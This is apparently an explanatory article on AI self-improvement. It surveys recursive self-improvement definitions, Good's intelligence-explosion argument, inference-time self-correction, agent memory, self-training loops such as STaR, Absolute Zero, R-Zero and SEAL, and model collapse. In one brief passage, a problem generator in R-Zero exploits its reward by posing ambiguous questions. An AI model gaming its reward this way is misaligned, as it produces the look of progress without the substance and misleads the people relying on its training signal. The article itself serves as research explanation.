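# Self-Correction, Self-Training and Automated AI Research: How to Tell Which One Compounds

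## What "self-improvement" can mean

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence is any process in which an AI system helps to improve its own output, itself, or the system that replaces it. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as a possible route to machines far more capable than people. Parts of it are now ordinary engineering practice. The term covers activities that differ greatly in what they change and how long the change lasts.

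Suppose a language model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The checker rejects a step and returns an error message, the model rewrites the step, and after several rounds the checker accepts the proof. This process improves the proof without changing the model.

Suppose next that the model's developer collects thousands of its proofs and trains it further on the ones that the checker accepted. If this works, the retrained model proves theorems that the old one missed. This follows a method called STaR, in which a model samples worked solutions and the developer trains it on those that reach the correct answer, then repeats the cycle.

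An AI system can also work on the training process. At every release, Anthropic gives its new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an average speed-up of about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If engineers could achieve such a gain on the next large model, it would cost less to train, and they could spend the savings on making it bigger or trying out more ideas.

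### What changes in each case

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. Training adjusts the weights, at first so that the network predicts how a text continues. Inference means running the trained network to produce output, which doesn't change the weights. Both use computing power, or compute. The proof repair happens entirely at inference, so the model retains nothing from the checker's error messages afterwards. Retraining on accepted proofs changes the weights and affects every later problem. Writing faster training code doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote it, but it reduces the compute needed to train another model.

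Algorithmic efficiency, a standard measure, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that reaches the same level with half the compute therefore doubles algorithmic efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700. They add that a fuller account would also cover practical abilities and the way some gains depend on scale.

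Efficiency measures how much compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Researchers often measure capability itself with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Cunningham and colleagues also use it, though they acknowledge that it has flaws. A developer who uses ten times the compute with an unchanged method will normally get a model with a higher ECI but no gain in efficiency.

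### A vocabulary that blurs the cases

Papers describe models that self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-distil, self-evolve and self-verify. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that this vocabulary hides large differences in ambition. Self-refinement usually means revising a draft with the weights frozen. In self-rewarding training, a model grades its own responses, and the grades guide updates to its weights. A self-evolving agent may rewrite its harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model, without changing the weights.

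To replace these words, Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. One axis is what the system improves.

| Category | What gets better | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time self-evolution | Answers, the harness, or weights adjusted during use | 393 |
| Training-time self-iteration | Weights, in a training phase that uses data or rewards the system generated | 340 |
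| Self-evaluation | The verifier, meaning whatever judges an output right or wrong | 318 |
| Auto research | The research process itself | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is how closed the loop is, which depends on who validates an improvement. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, a person audits the outcomes, and an automatic signal, such as a test suite, is used for routine checks. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers are in the middle, with a fixed external standard of what counts as better. The counts reflect little more than where people publish, because the sample favours recent and busy topics and AI companies disclose only part of what they do.

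The grid puts proof repair, retraining and work on training code in three different columns, which is better than calling them all self-improvement. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show when improvements in different cells are part of one connected development. A system that improves its answers, then its verifier, then its research method occupies three cells, and whether its gains compound depends on the connection between those improvements.

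### Rival senses of recursive self-improvement

People usually call this connection recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they mean different things by the term. In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses risk from frontier AI, two researchers who co-wrote the *Economics* paper found agreement only that RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models get better. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. That usage is broad, because almost any technology contributes something to its own improvement, as computers do when engineers use them to design new chips.

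Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant, and super-exponentially when that rate keeps rising. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates the difference with a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

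In Anthropic's essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark require RSI to be fully autonomous, with an AI system able to design and develop its own successor without people, and they write that "we are not there yet". OpenAI, in a statement quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*, reported "early signs" of RSI in current systems. The two companies may not disagree about the facts, because OpenAI appears to use the term more loosely. Clark has also used it in more than one sense. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the terminology since 1965, records his distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up in a compounding way.

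Autonomy and acceleration can occur separately. An AI system might build its successor without human help but take longer with each generation. A company's progress might also speed up every year because AI carries out its projects faster and faster, even though human researchers still choose every project.

Self-improvement has at least one more sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Phil Schmid's website, requires the system to improve its judging as well as its scores, so that later rounds face a harder test. Chen and colleagues similarly call self-improvement open-ended only when a system changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement as well as itself. The METR researchers gave up on recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even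 when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The expectation that self-improvement will accelerate goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

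If Good's premises are true, the machine can produce a better machine, and perhaps that one can produce another. But the premises don't establish how large each step is or how long it takes. To conclude that there will be an explosion, Good must also assume that the difficulty of finding improvements doesn't grow fast enough to offset the added ability.

In a hypothetical example, each generation of machines is 10 percent better at research than the one before. If each new step also takes 5 percent more work than the last, each generation takes about 5 percent less time than the previous one, and progress accelerates. If each step takes 20 percent more work, each generation takes about 9 percent more time, and progress slows, even though each machine still designs its own successor and the machines keep getting better without end.

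David Chalmers, a philosopher who defended a version of the argument in 2010, made the assumption explicit in his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence for the kind of growth their arguments require. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy catches come first. Cunningham and colleagues likewise hold that fully automating AI research might not produce an explosion, either because ideas get harder to find or because a scarce input, such as compute for experiments, limits the loop. How fast AI research gets harder is an empirical question that Good's definitions don't settle.

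### Four questions

Four questions separate the cases better than the word "self-improvement" does.

1. Does the change outlast the task?
2. Do later systems inherit it?
3. Does it make the next improvement easier to produce?
4. Does the rate of progress rise with outside inputs held fixed?

Chen and colleagues find that the changes a system makes while in use vary widely in how long they last. A revised answer helps only with the task at hand, an update to the weights may last for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. Sunehag (2026) stresses in *From Grind to Grasp*, a Google DeepMind paper, that whether a system has improved also depends on where one draws its boundary. If the repaired proof goes into a file that the agent consults next week, the agent has improved but the model inside it has not.

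A lasting change to one system may not reach its successor. When developers train their next model from scratch, the skill that retraining put into the old weights carries over only if they reuse something from the old model, such as the proofs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines "operational closure" as the fraction of a potential gain that survives the whole development process. This fraction can be low even for a highly autonomous system if its contributions fail evaluation, are unsafe to run, or never reach a successor. Similarly, the 52-fold figure from Anthropic's speed test concerns a small practice model, and the next Claude benefits only to the extent that the same tricks work on the code that trains it.

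A successor may inherit an improvement that does not make it better at building models, such as the ability to prove more theorems. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem from industrial practice called "scientific amnesia". Developers retrain a model in successive campaigns, and the model keeps the behaviour it has learned, but no knowledge builds up about how to run the next campaign.

"Easier" also needs a point of comparison. The third question is whether the next improvement takes less work than it would have without the change. Sunehag sets a stricter test for RSI. The old system must have helped to produce the new one, and the new one must then make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. This must continue through a series of successors. Sunehag measures each improvement from the system that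 makes it, because a successor can reach an old milestone with little work but still need as much work as before for the next advance. If the improvements are all the same size, the series must also end, because work counted in whole steps can decrease only a finite number of times.

The difference between the two comparisons explains why easier improvements need not mean faster progress. A good software library saves work on every later project, but those projects may still take more work than earlier ones because the remaining problems are harder. AI agents can also reduce the human effort behind each improvement while increasing the computation it requires. Progress then speeds up as long as people are the scarce input and compute is plentiful, but the effect may disappear once compute stops growing. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a second survey with the same main title, Wu, Xu,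 Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that existing systems retain useful changes and in limited settings improve how they produce later ones, but they find no demonstration of reliable acceleration.

Holding outside inputs fixed guards against the common mistake of treating any speedup in AI progress as self-improvement. Progress can also speed up because companies buy more chips, hire more people and gather more training material. Sunehag cites GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which reported 7.38 billion saved code changes in September 2026, more than five times the figure of a year earlier. Some of that code ends up in training data. Burtsev considers rapid growth neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Heavy spending can produce rapid growth without such a loop, and a loop that has only just become self-amplifying may start too slowly for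 anyone to notice.

Even a real acceleration may not last. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad also cites United Nations projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

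## Self-correction at inference

In self-correction at inference, a model criticises and revises its own output within a task, as when it repairs a proof using a checker's error messages. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made a simple version of the method popular. A single model responds to three prompts in turn. It first writes a draft, then uses the task and the draft to identify specific faults and suggest fixes, and finally revises the draft using that criticism. The last two steps repeat for a set number of rounds or until the criticism contains a signal to stop, and the last revision becomes the answer. Each revision prompt includes the earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

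In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its criticism is that this is slow and that a formula would be better, and the revised program computes N(N+1)/2.

The criticism may come from the model alone, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, or draw on outside feedback from a test suite, proof checker or search engine. Most of the dispute is about the intrinsic kind.

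### Other ways to spend compute on an answer

Self-correction is one of several methods that use extra compute at inference to get a better answer. In parallel sampling, the model answers the same question many times without seeing its earlier attempts, and a majority vote or a verifier picks one. Search keeps a pool of candidates, scores them, and directs further attempts to the most promising.

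Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, do much of this self-correction within a single response. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and the models learn to write long chains of reasoning in which they try steps, check them and sometimes start again. They do this without a separate prompt for criticism, and they normally stop on their own. Developers can also prolong the reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that blocks the model's end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait", which encourages the model to reconsider what it has written.

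The value of parallel sampling depends on how well the system chooses among the answers. Suppose a model makes ten independent attempts at a problem, each with a 20 percent chance of being right. All ten fail with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so with a perfect verifier the system succeeds about 89 percent of the time. Without a verifier, a random pick is right 20 percent of the time, however many attempts the model makes. A vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

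The figure of 89 percent is also correct only if every problem is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest still averages 20 percent, but ten attempts at each problem don't raise its score.

### The early debate

Madaan and colleagues tested their loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were large where quality was a matter of preference. Raters preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses 74.6 percent of the time and its first drafts 25.4 percent. In mathematics, revision raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT rarely found its own errors, and its feedback on 94 percent of the maths problems was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics grew to more than 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the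 current answer was wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several reported successes had depended on outside help. Some experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on a set of school maths problems. Without it, the score fell to 74.7 percent after two rounds of revision, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent.

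Huang and colleagues also objected to the comparisons. Copies of a model that debated each other's answers reached 83.0 percent with nine responses, but a simple vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2 percent. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text that included a long list of concepts, and revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67 percent. Huang and colleagues wrote a clearer first prompt, which scored 81.8 percent without revision. Revising the resulting drafts lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

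In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) treated self-correction as a skill a model could learn. Their starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6 percent of a set of competition maths problems at the first attempt, but only 41.4 percent when asked to correct itself. Further training on examples of successful corrections barely helped. Models trained this way tended to give their best answer first and then change little or nothing.

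SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that the model can't earn the reward just by answering better at the start. The second rewards both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The trained model scored 60.0 percent on its first attempt and 64.4 percent on its second. It needed correct answers during training but not during testing. Because SCoRe changes the model's weights, the skill lasts beyond a single task.

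### Why repeated revision levels off

Two rates determine what another round of revision does. Let f be the share of wrong answers that it fixes and b the share of right answers that it breaks. If a is the current accuracy, the next round gives

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Repeated self-correction moves accuracy toward f/(f + b), where the two effects cancel out, so it lowers the accuracy of a model that starts above that level. With f = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a model that starts at 50 percent rises to 55 percent, then to 58.5 percent, and levels off at 67 percent. Each round closes 30 percent of the remaining gap. With the same rates, a model that starts at 80 percent falls to 76 percent after one round and eventually to 67 percent.

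Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds of revision with eight models and eight datasets. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy curves, which closely matched the results. Changing the starting accuracy didn't change the final accuracy. When a perfect verifier protected every right answer, so that b was zero, accuracy climbed towards 100 percent.

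How often a model changes right answers to wrong ones depends partly on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a range of tasks with no outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. On that task, the models changed few right answers to wrong ones, and revision removed about two thirds of their errors on average. Gains were smaller and less consistent on other reasoning and knowledge questions. The table below applies the plateau formula to results from the two studies, with f and b calculated from the published counts.

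| Model and test | Source | First answer | After one revision | f | b | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition maths, before SCoRe | Kumar and colleagues | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% |
| The same model after SCoRe | Kumar and colleagues | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |
| Mistral Large, logical formulas | Stav and colleagues | 34.6% | 65.0% | 49.7% | 6.1% | 89% |
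| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert multiple-choice questions | Stav and colleagues | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 37% |

The plateaus are extrapolated from a single round and assume that both rates stay constant. Kumar and colleagues trained their model for only one revision and warn that later revisions may help less. Even so, the table shows that SCoRe worked mainly by teaching the model to keep right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed a fair number of its wrong answers to the expert questions, but it changed nearly as many right answers to wrong ones.

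### Self-correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models recheck their answers without being asked. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps. The study collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90 percent of the reasoning between one such answer and the next only confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases less than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

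Reasoning models may still correct themselves, because the count leaves out any error that a model fixes before its first answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models, even those without special training in self-correction, can recover from errors that researchers insert in the middle of their reasoning. Kang and colleagues also found that training on examples with more re-examination produced better models, but almost all of the improvement was in the first answer.

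*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared separate rounds of revision with independent attempts on maths and programming problems, using Gemini 2.5 and several open models. Independent attempts did better for the same number of solutions. The longer prompts used in revision weren't the main cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant code did no harm. The models explored less once they had seen an earlier solution, reasoning more briefly and producing solutions that were more alike and sometimes identical.

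*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the opposite. Across five open models and three benchmarks, chains that built on earlier attempts beat independent ones in 95.6 percent of configurations. How each paper matched the two methods may explain part of the conflict. Sharma and Chopra gave both methods the same number of tokens, while Gu and colleagues gave them the same number of solutions, which favours independent attempts if revisions are shorter.

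A third experiment helps to explain when revision stalls. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) looked for "attractors", sets of answers that a revision loop rarely leaves once it has entered them. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8 percent of runs entered one within four rounds. This is harmless if the answers are right, but sometimes one run settled on a right answer and another run on the same question settled on a wrong one. Switching between two different models made attractors less common and let the loop solve 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent attempts with the same compute. Revision can therefore reach answers that resampling misses, provided something keeps it from repeating the same ideas. The models in these comparisons are well behind the best of late 2026, so the general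 pattern is a better guide than the exact numbers.

Strong systems now combine all these methods. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. For each problem, the system wrote 384 proofs and had two of the versions judge each proof 16 times in total. It accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favourable. Otherwise it used up to 16 of the best proofs and the criticisms of them to produce 192 revisions for the next round.

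The system had accepted proofs for 13 of 30 practice problems after the first round and 23 after the second, but only 25 after the eighth. Its verifier was deliberately strict, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a right one only delays it. On a sample of difficult proofs, the verifier accepted about 1 percent of the wrong ones and rejected 81 percent of the right ones. When the researchers lowered the requirement to 14 favourable judgments out of 16, it accepted 17 percent of the wrong proofs.

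At the Olympiad, the verifier still gave too much credit to proofs of two problems for which the official graders awarded one point each, so it put the system's total at roughly 32 points. An independent panel of models from other companies made the same mistake, and more judgments from similar models won't remove an error they all share.

### Higher scores without a better model

Such systems can raise scores sharply without changing the model. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used three commercial models they couldn't retrain. When each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose its own best, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent, Grok-4 21.4 percent and GPT-5 38.1 percent. With a loop of drafting, checking and revising, each model solved five of the six problems. The gain came from prompts the two researchers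 wrote and from extra compute for each problem. The models were no better afterwards at designing such a loop or training a successor.

This kind of progress can look like acceleration. Suppose a company never changes its model but doubles its attempts at each problem every year, starting from one. Each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of success, and a perfect verifier picks out any correct answer. The company's score in successive years is 20, 36, 59, 83 and 97 percent. The yearly gains are 16, 23, 24 and 14 points, so someone who looked only at the first few years would see progress speeding up. All of the gains come from more compute, and they shrink once few problems are left to solve.

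Comparisons of models can mislead in the same way. Algorithmic efficiency counts only training compute. If an older model matches a newer one by reasoning ten times as long, a chart of scores against training compute shows a gain in efficiency, although the developer has only moved compute from training to use. A better training method saves compute permanently, while long reasoning uses extra compute on every question. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites an analysis of 34 ways to use compute at inference, in which the best result was 7.1 points above ordinary step-by-step reasoning and took about 20 times the compute.

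The extra compute spent on self-correction contributes to research only if researchers or a later system can use the output, for example as training code that needs less compute or as corrected answers for retraining. A higher benchmark score doesn't by itself make the output usable in this way.

### Agents that keep notes

Some agents write down what worked or failed after each task, and the harness adds the relevant notes to the prompt when a similar task comes up. The notes may grow into "skills", which are reusable instructions, sometimes with code. According to *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), AI researchers often claim that such memory should let agents improve without limit.

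Notes do help in some settings. In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026), memory raised one agent's overall score from 19.09 to 30.78 and another's from 10.75 to 18.31, and both used fewer tokens and less time. The content of the notes also matters. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested an agent that had to find and use the right software tools over long series of tasks. The agent finished in the fewest steps with notes on successes alone, and adding notes on failures helped it find more of the tools it needed.

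However, agents are not always good at writing their own lessons. Chen and colleagues report a test in which skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes another problem, which is that a rule an agent learned from one type of programming error may later enter its prompts for unrelated tasks.

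Agents that do AI research are the most relevant case, because better notes might help them speed up further improvements. In *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, Jaiswal (2026) gave agents six machine-learning tasks, with 40 attempts at each and a ten-minute limit on every training run. Sharing notes across tasks improved results on four tasks, made almost no difference on one and worsened results on the other. One useful lesson was to look for delays in the data supply before changing the model.

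*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) distinguishes a faster start from faster progress. All five agents reached good solutions sooner on average when they kept their notes, mainly because they found a first working solution earlier. When the researchers excluded the time before that solution and compared equal numbers of attempts, only the agent built on Claude Sonnet still clearly benefited from its notes, and that benefit disappeared once they subtracted the quality of the first solution. Final results didn't improve consistently. The strongest hint that gains accumulate was that notes helped more on later tasks in a synthetic series, but a longer history didn't always help.

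Notes are easy to copy, so a successor could inherit them even if its developer trains it from scratch. But the notes may not suit the successor. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model performed worse with another model's notes than with no notes, because the notes recorded the other model's own shortcuts along with knowledge of the task.

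## Training on self-generated data

Notes help an agent only while its harness keeps supplying them. Self-training stores the improvement in the model's weights by training the model on data that it, or a copy of it, generated. For example, a model can train on its own accepted proofs, then write new proofs for the next round of training.

Most reasoning models now learn from a close relative of this loop, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *LongZero* (2026) calls the standard recipe for reasoning. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. A common version then gives each attempt the weight

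(reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

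### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the loop for language models in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ten worked examples and asked it to reason through 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. Each round started again from the original GPT-J, so only the better data carried over.

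The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems. To avoid this, the researchers gave GPT-J the right answer as a hint for each question it had missed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained it on that reasoning as if GPT-J had produced it without the hint. Accuracy rose from 36.6 percent to 68.8 percent without hints and 72.5 percent with them. Training GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0 percent, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0 percent.

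The loop could also work on problems that the original model almost never solved. At first, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time, and longer ones almost never. Without hints, it learned to add numbers of each length only after it had mastered numbers one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, it added numbers of up to five digits correctly 89.5 percent of the time.

STaR's verifier checked only the final answer, so a random guess among five choices would pass 20 percent of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random to collect more right answers, more of those answers came from bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

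### Models that set their own problems

STaR relied on people for its problems and answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves small programming tasks. It must predict a program's output for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs the code to determine the right answer. The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that solve the task, except that it gets no reward if every attempt fails. The reward is therefore highest for tasks the model solves only rarely.

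A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 10.2 points on an average of coding and maths tests, rising from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more: a 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. Learning to set problems contributed only a little. A related model gained 7.0 points when trained both to set and to solve tasks, and 5.6 when trained only to solve them. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text.

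*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also does without the code checker. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, the answer treated as correct. The Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the ten answers that match the label, minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half the answers match. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver trains on those where three to seven answers match.

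The table shows average maths scores for three model sizes, and the share of the largest model's labels that Google's Gemini judged correct.

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Correct labels (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

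The largest model gained 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. The labels became less accurate because a majority vote is less reliable as questions get harder. GPT-4o rated more of the labels correct than Gemini did, but found a similar decline, from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds. Inaccurate labels can't fully explain the drop in performance, though, because the smallest model peaked when about 71 percent of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving with fewer than half right.

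Later systems try to keep the loop from stalling. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the training set. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes stalling to repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. The penalty compares only the wording of questions within a batch, so the Challenger can return to old questions in later rounds or test the same skill in new words. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge and trains it along with the other two roles, so the scoring can improve too.

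*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that self-play systems often plateau or collapse after a few rounds, and argues that they must seek out new information from outside. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau to a problem generator that exploits its reward. In R-Zero, for instance, the generator can earn its reward with an ambiguous question, which can split the Solver's answers just as a hard one can.

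### Models that write their own lessons

A model can also write the text it trains on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. The researchers fine-tune the model on the list, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. They try five lists for each passage and train the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

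Before this training, the model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5 percent. Training it on its own lists raised the score to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of practice at writing the lists, the score reached 47.0 percent, and further rounds added little. When the model learned several passages in sequence, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

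SEAL comes closer than STaR to making a model better at improving itself, because the model learns to produce better training data. But *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model controls only the data and some settings, while the procedure that turns them into new weights stays fixed. SEAL also needs questions with known answers to determine which lists work.

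### The gap between generating and verifying

When no outside source supplies the answers, a model can learn from its own output only if it can tell good attempts from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with the generation-verification gap. Let J be the average quality of a set of answers. Then

gap = J(answers after filtering) − J(answers before filtering).

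Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers are right, and its own checks accept 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 32 right and 24 wrong ones pass, so 57 percent of the filtered set is right, a gap of 17 points over the unfiltered set. If the checks accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many answers the model produced. The gain from a round of training is roughly the gap minus whatever the model fails to learn.

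Song and colleagues ran several rounds of self-training on school maths problems with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. Some of the apparent gain in the first round came from models learning to put the answer in the required format.

The gap depends on the task. For trivia questions, it was below one point even for a model that got 41 percent of them right, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Four-by-four sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could take advantage of this. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 9 percent of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points.

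Outside verifiers raise the limit on how much a model can improve by training on its own outputs. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable verifiers, followed by tests that run code, other models acting as judges, and a model's own confidence. They find that self-improvement is strongest where the verifier is most reliable, though they call this a qualitative pattern. But a reliable verifier doesn't guarantee stable training. They cite a study of coding models whose success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests graded every attempt correctly.

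### Model collapse

Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that R-Zero also undergoes model collapse, in which models trained on model output gradually lose variety and accuracy. The best-known evidence for model collapse is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. Chen and colleagues summarise its finding that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate.

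Sampling alone can make a model lose rare words. If one sentence in 1,000 uses a certain word, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of not including it. A model trained only on a sample that lacks the word will probably never use it, and neither will later models trained on that model's output.

The main reply is that developers can keep the real data. To see why this helps, suppose each generation of a model estimates an average from a fresh batch of the previous generation's output. Every batch adds a random error of the same typical size, so after t generations the variance of the total error is t times what it was after the first. Now suppose each generation instead pools the original data with all the batches produced so far. The newest batch makes up only 1/t of the pool, so it adds only 1/t² as much variance as the first batch did. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on,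 stays below 1.65 times the variance of the first generation, no matter how many generations follow.

Real models are more complicated, but Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the literature. Loops that run entirely on their own output degrade, and practical systems don't need to run that way. Nobody has established how much real data or outside checking is enough to prevent collapse. Preventing it also doesn't ensure progress, since a stable loop may still produce no further improvement.

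### New abilities or more reliable ones

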